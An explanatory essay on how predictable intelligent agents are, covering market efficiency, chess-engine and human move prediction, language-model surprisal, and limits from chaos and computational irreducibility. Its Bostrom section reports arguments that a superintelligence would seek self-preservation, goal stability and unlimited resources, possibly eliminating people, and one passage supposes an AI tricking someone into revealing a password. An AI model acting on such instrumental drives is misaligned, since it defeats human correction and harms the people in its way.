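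Traders still know quite a lot about what the price will do. It is twice as likely to fall in June as to rise, and it will move further at harvest if the summer is dry. Samuelson therefore claims only that successive price changes are uncorrelated, not that they are independent. Traders can't find a forecast that lets them make money on average, but they do know that the futures price will meet the ordinary market price on the last day, whatever happens before then.

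The theorem assumes that traders anticipate prices properly. Samuelson himself warned that it does not prove that real competitive markets work well. *Martingale-Like Behavior of Prices* (Sims, 1980) points out that prices in a competitive market need not be martingales, although they come close over short intervals.

### Errors that an observer cannot foresee

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* extends this idea from markets to agents. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to an observer if the observer cannot predict which way the agent's estimates will be wrong. A superintelligence may not know how many hydrogen atoms are in a particular star, but if people could work out that it would overestimate the number by 10 per cent, it could follow the same reasoning and correct its estimate. The estimate may still be badly wrong, as a market price may be.

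An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to an observer if its strategy always serves its own goals at least as well as the best strategy the observer can think of. Arbital's example is a machine that tries to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose the machine is efficient relative to an observer, and somebody predicts that it will follow plan X. If the observer notices that plan Y would produce more paperclips, they should reject the prediction. But they shouldn't conclude that the machine will follow Y, because it may have found a plan better than either. If it does follow X, then X was better than the observer thought or Y was worse, as with Deep Blue's surprising move. Efficiency thus lets an observer rule out some actions, which makes the machine weakly predictable in Bellot and colleagues' sense.

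Whether an agent is efficient depends on the observer. Arbital advises ordinary chess players to treat a modern chess program as efficient relative to themselves, because they will never find a mistake in its play that they can understand. It doesn't give the same advice to a grandmaster with hours to think. It also doesn't regard companies as efficient, because a company's share price often jumps when it dismisses a chief executive whom investors had considered a bad choice for years.

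One reader of the page offers a proof that a superintelligence must be efficient at everything. Suppose it corrects any bias it knows about and is better than people at every task, including predicting its own remaining errors. If people could predict an error, it could too, and would already have corrected it. The proof applies only to an agent that is better at every task, and another reader objects that people usually discuss systems smarter than humans in some ways but not others. Such a system could easily have a bias that its users have learned to expect. The reply on the page concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument requires.

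It is also difficult to define efficiency precisely for an agent that, like the chess player, cannot work out everything its beliefs imply. Alignment Research Center's *Research update* attempts something similar for methods that estimate the value of a mathematical expression from incomplete arguments about it. The Center, a non-profit research group, wants such a method to have unpredictable errors. If G(Y | Π) is the estimate of an expression Y given a set of arguments Π, one natural way to state the requirement is:

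G(Y − G(Y | Π) | Π) = 0

This means that when the method estimates its own error from the same arguments, the estimate is zero. For Samuelson's traders, the corresponding property follows from the laws of probability. The Center found that requiring it of an estimator has important drawbacks, because the estimator has to estimate its own output.

### Bostrom's three grounds for prediction

An observer has to know something about an agent's goals to foresee where its actions will lead. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that knowing the agent is intelligent is not enough, because more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. A superintelligence might, for example, want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom nevertheless gives three grounds for predicting what a superintelligence will try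 to do.

First, an agent can be predictable by design. If its makers can give it a stable goal of their choosing, we can predict that it will pursue that goal, and that it will do so more resourcefully the more intelligent it is. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win because they had written the procedure it used to compare moves.

An agent's motives might also be predictable through inheritance. If engineers created a digital mind by copying a person's brain in detail, it might keep that person's motives, even after they made it much more intelligent. Bostrom cautions that the copying or the later enhancement could easily corrupt those motives.

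His remaining ground, convergent instrumental reasons, requires much less knowledge of the agent. Some things are useful for almost any final goal, so an intelligent agent is likely to seek them whatever it ultimately wants. Bostrom discusses five:

- **Self-preservation:** an agent that still exists in the future can go on working towards its goal.
- **Keeping its present goals:** if its goals change, its future self will stop working towards the current ones.
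- **Cognitive enhancement:** better reasoning leads to better decisions.
- **Better technology:** the agent can get more of what it wants from the same materials.
- **Resources:** it can use matter, energy and computing power for nearly any project.

Bostrom thinks that predicting an agent's intermediate aims becomes more useful as agents become more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help it achieve its final goal. Its intermediate aims are therefore easier to foresee, even for someone who knows almost nothing about that goal.

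All five have exceptions. An agent may change its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, or simplify them to use less storage. It may not need to be clever if it has good advisers. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An agent that arrives late among equally powerful competitors may find no resources left to claim.

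Showing that something would be useful for most goals also doesn't show that an agent will pursue it. Most people could use more money, but many turn down a better-paid job because of what they would have to give up for it. To predict that an agent will seek resources, an observer needs to know that the benefit outweighs what the agent would have to give up in its situation. Bostrom's argument is therefore most convincing for an agent that has very ambitious goals and can expand without giving up much.

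Even then, Bostrom doesn't think the agent's behaviour will be easy to predict. It may find ways of acquiring resources that would never occur to us, perhaps by using undiscovered physical phenomena. We can predict that it will pursue the convergent aims, but not which actions it will take.

### When the outcome is predictable

Yudkowsky and Soares apply Vingean uncertainty to AI in general. They say that if they played the chess program Stockfish 17, they could not predict its moves but could easily predict the winner. Likewise, they expect that the smarter an AI is, the harder it will be to predict its exact actions and the easier to predict that it will achieve its goal. How much this helps an observer predict the result depends on what they know about the AI's goal, whether the AI can achieve it, and how precise the prediction needs to be.

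In chess, the rules supply the goal. If Deep Blue had been trying to lose, its skill would have made a loss as predictable as a win. Outside games, observers often have to infer an agent's goal from what it has achieved so far. Arbital suggests looking for a short description that fits all of the results and expecting similar results in future. But several goals can fit the same record, just as two world models fitted the record of the medical system. A person who always arrives at work by nine may want to be punctual or to get a parking space, and these goals lead to different forecasts for the day the car park closes. This approach also assumes that the agent has a stable goal, and whether current AI models do is an open question.

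Sometimes an observer can recognise a good way of doing something without knowing the final goal. Arbital describes a hypothetical case in which we find a huge alien machine containing superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently, and that something intelligent designed them, without knowing what the machine was for.

The agent also has to be capable of success, which in a contest depends on the opponent. The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, predicts results from only the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated 200 points higher than their opponent can expect to score 76 per cent, counting a draw as half a win, and one rated 400 points higher can expect 91 per cent. If both players improve by 500 points, the forecast stays the same. Observers can be sure that Stockfish will beat them, but they have no such reason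 to be confident about which of two identical copies of Stockfish will beat the other. Similarly, if two superintelligences want incompatible things, neither one's intelligence is a reason to expect it to succeed.

Some tasks don't reward intelligence. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes problems in which the solution is like a single inaccessible peak in a flat landscape, so extra thought brings an agent no closer to it. Guessing a long random password in three attempts is such a problem, and a superintelligence has no better chance than anyone else. But it might be able to trick the owner into revealing the password, so an observer can be confident it will fail only if they know it has no other way in.

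Outcomes are easier to forecast than actions partly because forecasts of outcomes are less specific. An observer who expects Kasparov to win as Black has ruled out every final position in which Black doesn't win, but a vast number remain, so they can't say where the pieces will stand. A forecast can even be so vague that it would be true whatever the agent did. One of Yudkowsky's readers observed that being 99.9999 per cent sure of a result that covers 99.9999 per cent of all possibilities amounts to knowing nothing. A fair test is to compare the forecast with what would probably happen without the agent's efforts. The airport forecast passes easily, because a car that turned at random would hardly ever get there in time.

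Even a specific and correct forecast of this kind covers only the features of the outcome that the agent is steering towards. The passenger can predict that they will reach the airport, but not whether they will pass the cathedral on the way. If the friend doesn't care about the cathedral, knowing the friend's goal doesn't help with that question, and the passenger would have to predict the individual turns.

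Some of these unforeseen effects may matter a great deal to the observer. Bostrom considers a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. Its makers could confidently predict that it would produce a great many digits. But he argues that it would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate potential threats, possibly including people. A forecast of the digits alone would be correct but would omit what the machine did to the rest of the world to produce them.

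## Does skill make an agent easier to predict for an observer with more skill?

Vinge's principle is about observers less capable than their target. In chess, the observer can also be more capable, because programs have long played better than any human. Websites keep records of billions of games between rated players, so researchers can measure how often forecasts of the next move are correct.

### How skill affects a choice

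A simple formula shows why a target's skill can help one observer and not another. Suppose a player has three possible moves, worth 0, −0.5 and −1, and chooses each with a probability proportional to:

exp(skill × value)

A player with a skill of 0 picks at random. The higher the skill, the more strongly the player favours the better moves.

| | Skill 1 | Skill 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the best move | 0.51 | 0.87 |
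| Chance of the middle move | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Chance of the worst move | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Log loss of an observer who knows the values | 1.02 | 0.44 |
| Log loss of an observer who does not | 1.10 | 1.10 |

An observer who knows what each move is worth and how skilled the player is can calculate the exact probability of each move. Raising the player's skill from 1 to 4 more than halves this observer's log loss. An observer who can't tell good moves from bad has to give each move a probability of one third, so their log loss stays the same when the player's skill increases.

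Being wrong about the values is worse than not knowing them. An observer who wrongly believes that the middle move is best, and always predicts it, is right 31 per cent of the time for a player of skill 1 but only 12 per cent of the time for a player of skill 4, so this observer finds the more skilled player harder to predict.

### Agreement with a chess engine

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, fitted a more elaborate formula of this kind to tournament games. They chose games in which both players had ratings close to the same round number, from 1600 to 2700. The chess program Rybka 3 then estimated the value, in pawns, of up to fifty moves in each position. If a move is worse than the best one by δ, the formula gives it a weight of:

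y = exp(−(δ/s)^c)

Here s and c describe the player. Regan and Haworth call s sensitivity, and a player with a smaller s notices smaller differences between moves. They call c consistency, because it governs how reliably the player avoids moves the player recognizes as inferior. Each move then has probability p₀^(1/y), where p₀ is the probability of the best move, set so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

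In games from 2006 to 2009, s was 0.168 for players rated 1600 and 0.080 for players rated 2700, while c was 0.436 and 0.513 respectively. In a level position with only two possible moves, one of them 0.65 of a pawn worse than the other, the formula gives the 1600 player a 75 per cent chance of choosing the better move and the 2700 player an 86 per cent chance. (Regan and Haworth shrink large differences, so δ here is 0.5.)

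Most real chess positions offer many more than two moves. Players rated 1600 played the first choice of the chess engine Rybka 42.9 per cent of the time, compared with 48.3 per cent for players rated 2200 and 56.3 per cent for players rated 2700. Someone who always predicted Rybka's first choice would therefore have been right more often about better players.

Even so, this forecast would have been wrong on more than two in five of the best players' moves. One reason is that Rybka was not much stronger than they were. Estimates by one of its designers imply that it played at roughly a 2650 to 2700 level at the search depth used. Another reason is that many positions have several good moves. If five moves are almost equally good, Regan and Haworth expect a player to choose each of them about 20 per cent of the time.

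Predictability may not rise equally with skill at every level. *CSE702 Week 3*, a set of seminar notes from the University at Buffalo, plots agreement with an engine against rating for games from 2010 to 2019, and the points lie on a curve. Part of the curvature may come from the ratings, which the notes treat as unreliable below 2000.

### Weaker programs and weaker players

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested whether weaker chess programs are better at predicting weaker players. They drew 10,000 Lichess games from each of nine rating bands, from 1100 to 1900, using only games in which both players were in the same band. They left out each player's first five moves, which people often memorize, and any move made with less than thirty seconds on the clock. This left about 500,000 positions per band.

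They first tried Stockfish, which was the computer world champion at the time, in fifteen versions that searched between one and fifteen single moves ahead. The versions correctly predicted between 33 and 41 per cent of human moves, and every version was more accurate for stronger players. The version with the deepest search was about five percentage points more accurate for players rated 1900 than for players rated 1100.

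The strongest version of Stockfish predicted players better than the weaker versions did at almost every level, including players it would have beaten easily. A program with a shallow search makes different mistakes from a human beginner. Accuracy did not rise steadily with search depth, though. The version that searched one move ahead reached 39.1 per cent at its best, compared with 35.4 per cent for the version that searched five ahead. From depth 11 to depth 15, Stockfish became considerably stronger but hardly any better at predicting people.

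McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also tested eight versions of Leela, a program that learns chess by playing against itself, from different stages of its training. The best predicted 46 per cent of human moves, but accuracy hardly varied with the players' ratings. One version predicted 40 per cent of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. The narrow range of ratings may partly explain this. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) also included stronger players. Leela's strongest version predicted 40.0 per cent of moves by players rated up to 1600, 44.3 per cent between 1600 and 2000, and 47.8 per cent above 2000.

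McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also recorded how often the programs chose the same move as one another, so we can treat Leela as the target and follow it from near-random play to great strength. The version numbers below are Leela's internal ratings, which are not comparable with human ratings.

| Version of Leela to predict | Predicted by an early Leela (1000) | Predicted by Stockfish at depth 15 |
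|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 44% | 28% |
| 2200 | 36% | 35% |
| 2700 | 31% | 40% |
| 3200 | 28% | 47% |

As Leela improved, it became easier for a strong program to predict and harder for a weak one. The weak program's results need some caution because it is an earlier version of Leela, and versions from nearby stages of training tend to play alike. The strong program, Stockfish, is not a version of Leela, so this concern doesn't apply to it. Although Stockfish and Leela are both very strong players, they chose the same move less than half the time.

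### Maia

To predict humans better, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia. It has the same kind of neural network as Leela, but they trained it to predict the moves people played in human games. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players in one rating band.

Every version of Maia predicted players in all nine bands better than any version of Stockfish or Leela did. Maia's accuracy ranged from 46 per cent, when the version trained on 1900-rated players predicted 1100-rated ones, to nearly 53 per cent. Each version did best on players at or slightly above the level of its training games. The 1100 version, trained without any expert games, therefore predicted weak players better than a world-champion engine did.

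Maia does not look ahead. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added the kind of search that makes Leela strong, Maia's accuracy fell by five to ten percentage points. Showing it each player's previous six moves raised accuracy by about three points. A better player wouldn't need those moves, since the best move depends almost entirely on the current position, but they may help show what the human has been planning or overlooking.

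Later programs have improved on these scores. Tang and colleagues replaced the nine versions with Maia-2, a single program that takes both players' ratings into account, and reached an average of 53.3 per cent. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained Allie on 91 million games, treating moves like words in a text. It predicted 55.7 per cent of moves in a test on fast games. Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Chessformer*, scored 57.1 per cent on the same test.

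### Weak players are noisy and strong players are deep

The overall gains have been small, but Monroe and colleagues found that larger models improved predictions several times more for strong players than for weak ones. In their explanation, weak players' moves are simple to model but inconsistent, so even the best predictor would make some errors. Strong players are more consistent, but the reasons for their moves are harder to capture, so a better predictor can remove more of the error.

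This fits the formula with three moves. At skill 1, even the observer who knows everything relevant has a log loss of 1.02, so knowing the values of the moves reduces the loss by only 0.08. At skill 4, it reduces the loss by 0.66.

Monroe and colleagues were unsure whether the very best players were the most predictable, and Maia-3's results suggested they were not. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) tested Maia-3 on games with a slower time limit. Its accuracy rose from 52.1 per cent for players rated between 900 and 1200 to 61.2 per cent for those between 2500 and 2800, then fell to 58.0 per cent above 2800. Either the best players are less predictable or Maia-3 is not good enough to predict them. It was trained on relatively few of their games, and it does not search.

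Carlson's program, Matilda, supports the second explanation. It takes the sixteen moves that Maia-3 considers likeliest and has Stockfish evaluate them. It has learnt from human games how far to adjust Maia-3's probabilities in response. With a small further correction for each player's style, it had these results:

| Players' rating | Maia-3 alone | With Stockfish's evaluations and player style |
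|---|---|---|
| 2800–2900 | 60.8% | 62.3% |
| 2900–3000 | 59.8% | 64.1% |
| Above 3000 | 61.1% | 68.4% |

When the model had the help of search, the strongest players became the easiest to predict. Carlson also trained two smaller versions that differed only in whether they received Stockfish's evaluations. The evaluations reduced log loss by 2.3 per cent in the lowest of these three bands and by 9.6 per cent in the highest, so extra training data cannot explain the pattern. However, the highest band contains only 105 people, because most accounts with such high ratings belonged to programs or to players who had broken the website's rules.

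Matilda improved most where the move Maia-3 rated most likely failed tactically and the human played Stockfish's top move instead. When strong players chose a move other than Stockfish's top move, Matilda's forecasts were about 4 per cent worse than Maia-3's in log loss. A stronger player's analysis therefore helps to predict experts when they find the best move, but can make forecasts of their other moves worse.

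Zhang and colleagues had found an earlier sign of this when adding search to Allie improved its forecasts only for players rated about 2300 or higher. Carlson repeated the experiment in Go, where search made almost no difference to forecasts of amateurs but reduced log loss by about 2 per cent for professionals. The gain was similar for professionals in 2014–15 and in 2025, so they were probably not just repeating moves they had memorised from modern Go programs.

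Knowing something about the individual player improves forecasts more when the player is weaker. Among club players, Carlson found that adjusting the forecast to a player's style reduced log loss by 1.39 per cent at ratings between 1000 and 1250, but by only 0.28 per cent between 2250 and 2500. Monroe and colleagues also found that information about previous moves helped most with weak players.

### Knowing what a weaker player will miss

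Yudkowsky's point that predicting an opponent's mistakes is a problem of psychology applies even when the opponent is much weaker. A grandmaster can see that a beginner's queen is under attack, but to predict the beginner's next move, the grandmaster has to judge whether the beginner has noticed.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a serious mistake when given a low rating for the player and the best move when given a high one. They trained simple classifiers to identify from the program's internal states which of 172 chess concepts (such as a threat to a particular piece) applied to each position. The classifiers were right about 96 per cent of the time, whatever rating Maia-2 had received.

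So when Maia-2 predicts that a beginner will overlook a threat, its internal states generally still contain information about the threat. Jiao and colleagues showed that this information was enough to choose good moves. They retrained only the network's last layer, which converts its internal states into a move. At the lowest ratings, Maia-2 had chosen the best move in 14.4 per cent of these positions, and the retrained versions chose it in 82.8 per cent.

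Maia-2 can therefore represent a position in the same way for everyone but use that information differently depending on the player. Stockfish has the information about the position but no model of how a beginner will respond to it, which Maia-2 learnt from human games.

### Better language models and human readers

Researchers who study reading have run into the same difficulty. People generally spend less time on a word they expected. Researchers estimate how unexpected a word is using a language model's surprisal, its log loss on that word. If the model's predictions resemble the reader's, its surprisal should help predict how long the reader will look at each word.

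In early studies, the models that best predicted the next word also best predicted people's reading times. Oh and Linzen (2025) report in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that this relationship reversed in studies from about 2022. Newer models predict words so much better than people do that their surprisal has become a worse guide to what surprises a person.

Oh and Linzen blame the models' superhuman memory. A model reading that Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo will probably expect the last word, but many people will not. An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by age twelve, while developers trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion. Language models also keep an exact record of the text they have just processed, while people forget much of it. People also often commit to one reading of a sentence too early. In "The old man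 the boat", most people take "man" for a noun and have to start again. Language models show only mild difficulty, perhaps because they can keep several readings open at once.

Some experiments support this explanation. Models with less training data often match human reading times better, and so do models with restricted access to earlier words. By contrast, a shallower search did not make Stockfish's mistakes more humanlike. Whether a handicap makes a predictor more like its target depends on whether the target shares it. Human readers forget earlier words, but beginners at chess do not search every line of play to a fixed depth.

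These studies use a language model's own predictions in place of the reader's expectations, much as the Stockfish test used the program's own choice of move. They do not show that a powerful model would do badly if researchers trained it to predict reading times directly. Maia's success in chess suggests such training could help considerably.

The reversal is also not universal. For *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Chinese language models of five sizes on the same text and compared them with the eye movements of people reading Chinese. The largest had a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) as the smallest. They measured how much each model's surprisal improved a forecast of those movements based on word length and frequency.

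The largest model improved forecasts of total reading time more than twice as much as the smallest when people read a detective novel, but less than a third as much when they read encyclopaedia-style passages. A medium-sized model did best on news reports. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the larger models lost accuracy on the news and encyclopaedia texts as they moved away from simple statistics about which words tend to follow which. But the largest model moved just as far from those statistics on the novel as on the news reports, and its forecasts for the novel hardly suffered. The type of text may explain the difference, but the study included only one novel, so Zhu and colleagues could not separate the effect of fiction from anything else peculiar to that book.

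## Can a more intelligent agent foresee the outcomes of its own options?

An agent that chooses by consulting its world model has to forecast the outcome of each option. If those forecasts are wrong, the agent may cause something it didn't intend, and an observer who knew its goals and trusted its competence will be wrong too. An observer's ability to predict the results of an agent's actions therefore depends partly on the agent's own ability to predict them.

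In 1814, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could calculate the whole future from them. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that no agent in our universe could do this, however intelligent.

Three obstacles can prevent an agent from foreseeing the outcomes of its options. It may lack data, like someone choosing between two sealed boxes. The process it wants to forecast may be chaotic, so that tiny errors in its data grow until the forecast is useless. Or the process may be computationally irreducible, meaning that no method of finding the result takes substantially fewer steps than running the process. Even an agent that knows the starting point and the rules exactly may then have to work through every step.

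### Missing data

Suppose a prospector is deciding whether to drill. One site in ten in the region has oil. A seismic survey gives a positive result at 80 per cent of the sites with oil and 20 per cent of those without, and it has just given one here. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the chance of oil:

P(oil | positive) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.31

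A genius with the same figures should also put the chance at 31 per cent. A second, independent survey with a positive result would raise it to 64 per cent, but someone would have to carry out that survey first.

Bostrom had suggested that an AI might make itself more intelligent at an accelerating rate. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, replies that intelligence depends on prediction, and that an agent can't improve its predictions much by modifying itself. If the agent predicts by applying Bayes' rule, it could apply the rule more accurately until it made no errors, and calculate faster up to the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to choose a better prior, meaning the probabilities it starts from before it sees any data, because anything it learned from evidence would count as data. Any further improvement would require better data, which has to come from outside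 the agent.

Benthall concludes that an agent trying to predict better would mainly need faster hardware and better data. If these become harder to find as the agent improves, its intelligence may grow steadily rather than explosively. Benthall accepts that the argument is not decisive, since how hard it is to find better hardware and data depends on the agent's surroundings.

The limits on accuracy and speed are real, but Benthall doesn't show that any agent is close to them. To calculate 3 to the power of a million, a program could multiply by 3 almost a million times. Repeated squaring (3, 9, 81, 6,561 and so on) takes only 25 multiplications, though of larger numbers. A program that discovered this trick would become much faster on the same hardware.

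The claim about priors holds only for an ideal reasoner that has already considered every possible hypothesis, and real agents haven't. The onlooker who noticed that the program with the matches always left a multiple of four did not need to watch another game to do so. Similarly, a cleverer prospector might notice a sign of oil that everyone else had overlooked in old survey records. Thought alone can therefore improve predictions a good deal until an agent has drawn everything it can from its data, at which point Benthall's argument is convincing.

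Nobody knows in general where that point lies. In the comments on *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, one reader imagines a superintelligence that studies everything people have written about whether spinach causes some illness. In the reader's made-up numbers, it might narrow the estimated risk from between 30 and 70 per cent to between 56 and 68 per cent, then get no further without new measurements. Another reader replies that there is no universal limit, and that how far an agent can get varies by subject. It also depends on the agent's senses. A coin toss is pure chance to most people, but a robot with a high-speed camera may be able to see how the coin will land.

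### Chaos

Better measurement helps much less when a process is chaotic. In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting points lead to very different results, because the gap between them grows exponentially:

δ(t) = δ₀ · e^(λt)

Here δ₀ is the error in the agent's measurement of the starting point, δ(t) is the error in its forecast after time t, and λ is the rate of growth. The error grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, in each period of length 1/λ, which is the system's e-folding time. If the agent can tolerate an error of up to Δ, its forecast is good for a time:

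T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ₀)

If the agent now measures its starting state a thousand times more precisely, it gains only 6.9 e-folding times of foresight, because the natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9. To gain another 6.9, it would have to improve its measurements by another factor of a thousand.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has used chaos theory to argue that some skills have a low maximum, however intelligent the agent. Its simplest example is in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023). Three discs, each 2 centimetres in radius, stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table, with gaps of 5 centimetres between them. The player wants to keep a ball bouncing among them for as long as possible.

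If the ball arrives slightly off course, it strikes a slightly different part of the disc, where the surface faces another way. An error of db in the ball's position changes the angle of the surface by at least db/R, where R is the disc's radius. The ball's direction changes by twice that angle. By the time it has crossed the gap L to the next disc, it is off course by at least:

db × 2L/R = 5 · db

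So the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, becomes 2.4 centimetres after twelve bounces, which is enough to turn a direct hit on a disc into a miss. With a growth factor of exactly five, the forecast lasts as follows:

| Error at launch | Bounces before the error exceeds the disc's radius |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3 |
| A thousand times smaller | 7 |
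| A million times smaller (the width of an atom) | 11 |

Heninger treats the width of an atom as the quantum limit on how precisely the ball's position can be known. That is too strict, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle would allow the position of an 80-gram steel ball to be known millions of times more precisely. But thermal motion and rough surfaces would make the forecast fail before the quantum limit mattered, and even ten million times more precision would extend the forecast by only ten bounces.

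Simulations of the atmosphere, for example, are fairly reliable for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess from historical records for the same place, according to Heninger and Johnson. Short-range forecasts have kept improving, but at what looks like a linear rate. Heninger and Johnson guess that forecasters have been using exponentially more computing power on a problem that gets exponentially harder.

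An extra day's warning of a hurricane may give a town time to evacuate. But if forecast errors doubled daily, gaining one day would take the equivalent of halving the starting error, and gaining ten would take the equivalent of cutting it about a thousandfold. Errors caused by flaws in the forecasting model also grow this way, so a better model can extend the warning, as better instruments can.

Some features of a chaotic system can still be predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next year, but past records give a good idea of how many wet days there will be. Heninger and Johnson add that even such statistics may be unpredictable if they drift chaotically over time, or if the system can settle into several patterns of behaviour depending on how it starts.

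### Computational irreducibility

An agent can have exact data about a process with no randomness and still find the result hard to foresee. The standard examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. The physicist Stephen Wolfram made them famous. In the simplest kind, each cell's new colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours at the previous step. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

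Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, describes his favourite. Under Rule 30, a new cell is black in two cases: when the cell above and to the left is black and the other two are white, or when the cell above and to the left is white and at least one of the other two is black. Starting from one black cell, with # for black, the first five steps are:

```
step 0         #
step 1        ###
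step 2       ##..#
step 3      ##.####
step 4     ##..#...#
step 5    ##.####.###
```

Anyone can check these by hand. But Wolfram knows of no way to find row 1,000 without computing the earlier rows, which takes about a million cell updates.

Rule 158 differs from Rule 30 in only one of its eight entries: three black cells produce a black cell instead of a white one. Running it step by step to row 1,000 takes as many updates as running Rule 30, but Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, give a shortcut. Every even-numbered row n is a block of three black cells and one white cell, repeated n/2 times, followed by a single black cell. Row 1,000 is therefore 500 of these blocks plus a final black cell.

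Wolfram strongly suspects that Rule 30 has no comparable shortcut, and that many other systems are irreducible. He computed a billion cells of Rule 30's central column without finding any significant departure from randomness, and he failed to train a neural network to predict them. This is evidence that a shortcut would be hard to find, but it can't show that none exists.

In 2019, Stephen Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about the centre column of Rule 30. One is whether computing the column's nth cell always takes an amount of work at least proportional to n. All three were still open in October 2026, according to *Rule 30* on the hobbyist website Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) finds new ways to represent the pattern but does not prove a minimum amount of work for computing a cell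 in the centre column.

Even if the work were proven to grow in proportion to n, a very good shortcut could still exist. The number of updates needed to run the rule directly grows with n², so a shortcut might find the millionth cell in roughly a million operations instead of a trillion.

Mathematicians have proved some weaker results. Zwirn and Delahaye use a standard theorem to show that a universal computer, one that can run any program, cannot be sped up by more than a slowly growing factor. So an agent can find shortcuts for particular programs, but no single method can greatly speed up all of them.

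Rule 110, another of the 256, is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation if given a suitable starting row. Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, proved that predicting it is among the hardest problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. If a huge number of processors working in parallel could predict it dramatically faster, they could do the same for every such problem. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, but nobody has ruled it out. In a note on Wolfram Science, the website of his book *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram also calls its impossibility only a strong suspicion.

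*Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition* (2024), however, proves that every one-dimensional cellular automaton, including Rule 30, has a modest shortcut. A cell's state after two steps of Rule 30 depends on five neighbouring cells, so a table with 32 entries can give the result of both steps at once. Larger tables skip more steps. If the table grows suitably with n, the time needed to reach row n falls from the order of n² to the order of n²/log n, though the method uses more memory. An agent using it would still have to do most of the computation, but the result shows why a definition of irreducibility has to specify how large a saving would make a process reducible.

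### Making the idea precise

Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, note that Wolfram's book did not define irreducibility exactly, which Zwirn and Delahaye set out to do. It would be too strict to call a process irreducible only if any program that finds its nth state must first produce all the earlier states. A program could run Rule 30 with all the colours reversed and switch them back at the end, which would avoid producing the true earlier rows without taking any shortcut.

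The definition therefore allows a program to compute the earlier states in another form. The program must write down, in order, data from which a second program could recover each state in much less time than the best step-by-step simulation spends on an average step. A process is irreducible if every program that can find its nth state, for any n, works in this way.

Zwirn and Delahaye then prove that no program can find the states of an irreducible process substantially faster than the best step-by-step simulation. Because the process is irreducible, any program that finds its states passes through all of them in encoded form. We can add instructions that decode each state as it appears, and these add negligible work in total. The modified program is a step-by-step simulation that takes practically the same time as the original, so the original cannot be much faster than the best simulation.

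The definition requires a program that works for every n because any single answer can be stored in advance. A program that prints a stored copy of row 1,000 of Rule 30, for example, is very fast. Similarly, an agent that repeatedly faces the same choice can remember how it turned out last time, so irreducibility matters when the agent needs answers to new questions.

Zwirn and Delahaye did not prove that any particular process meets their definition, but they list Rule 30, Rule 110 and the sequence of prime numbers as candidates. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) still describes the irreducibility of Rule 110 as not yet rigorously proved. Rule 110 is universal, which means that for any given computation, some starting row makes it perform that computation. As Wolfram points out, universality doesn't show how long it must take to find a particular result. It therefore doesn't prove that Rule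 110 is irreducible, although some physicists have treated it as proof.

Chaos and irreducibility are separate obstacles to prediction. The logistic map, x → 4x(1 − x), is chaotic when applied repeatedly to a number between 0 and 1, yet it has an exact formula. If the starting number is sin²θ, the number after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ). This gives the number at any step directly, but any error in θ doubles with each step, so an agent that knew θ only approximately would soon be unable to predict the number. With Rule 30, the agent knows the starting state exactly but has no formula for skipping the intermediate steps.

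More computing power helps an agent predict an irreducible process, as long as the process runs more slowly than the agent can simulate it. An agent that can update a billion cells a second could predict a physical automaton that changes once a second, but not the same automaton running on a rival's computer as fast as its own.

### Coarse-graining

An agent rarely needs to know every detail of a result. *Prediction* (2010) notes that the air in an office contains about 10²⁵ molecules, whose paths become unpredictable after a few collisions. But someone deciding whether to turn on the heating only needs to forecast the temperature. Physicists call this kind of description coarse-grained because it treats many detailed states as the same.

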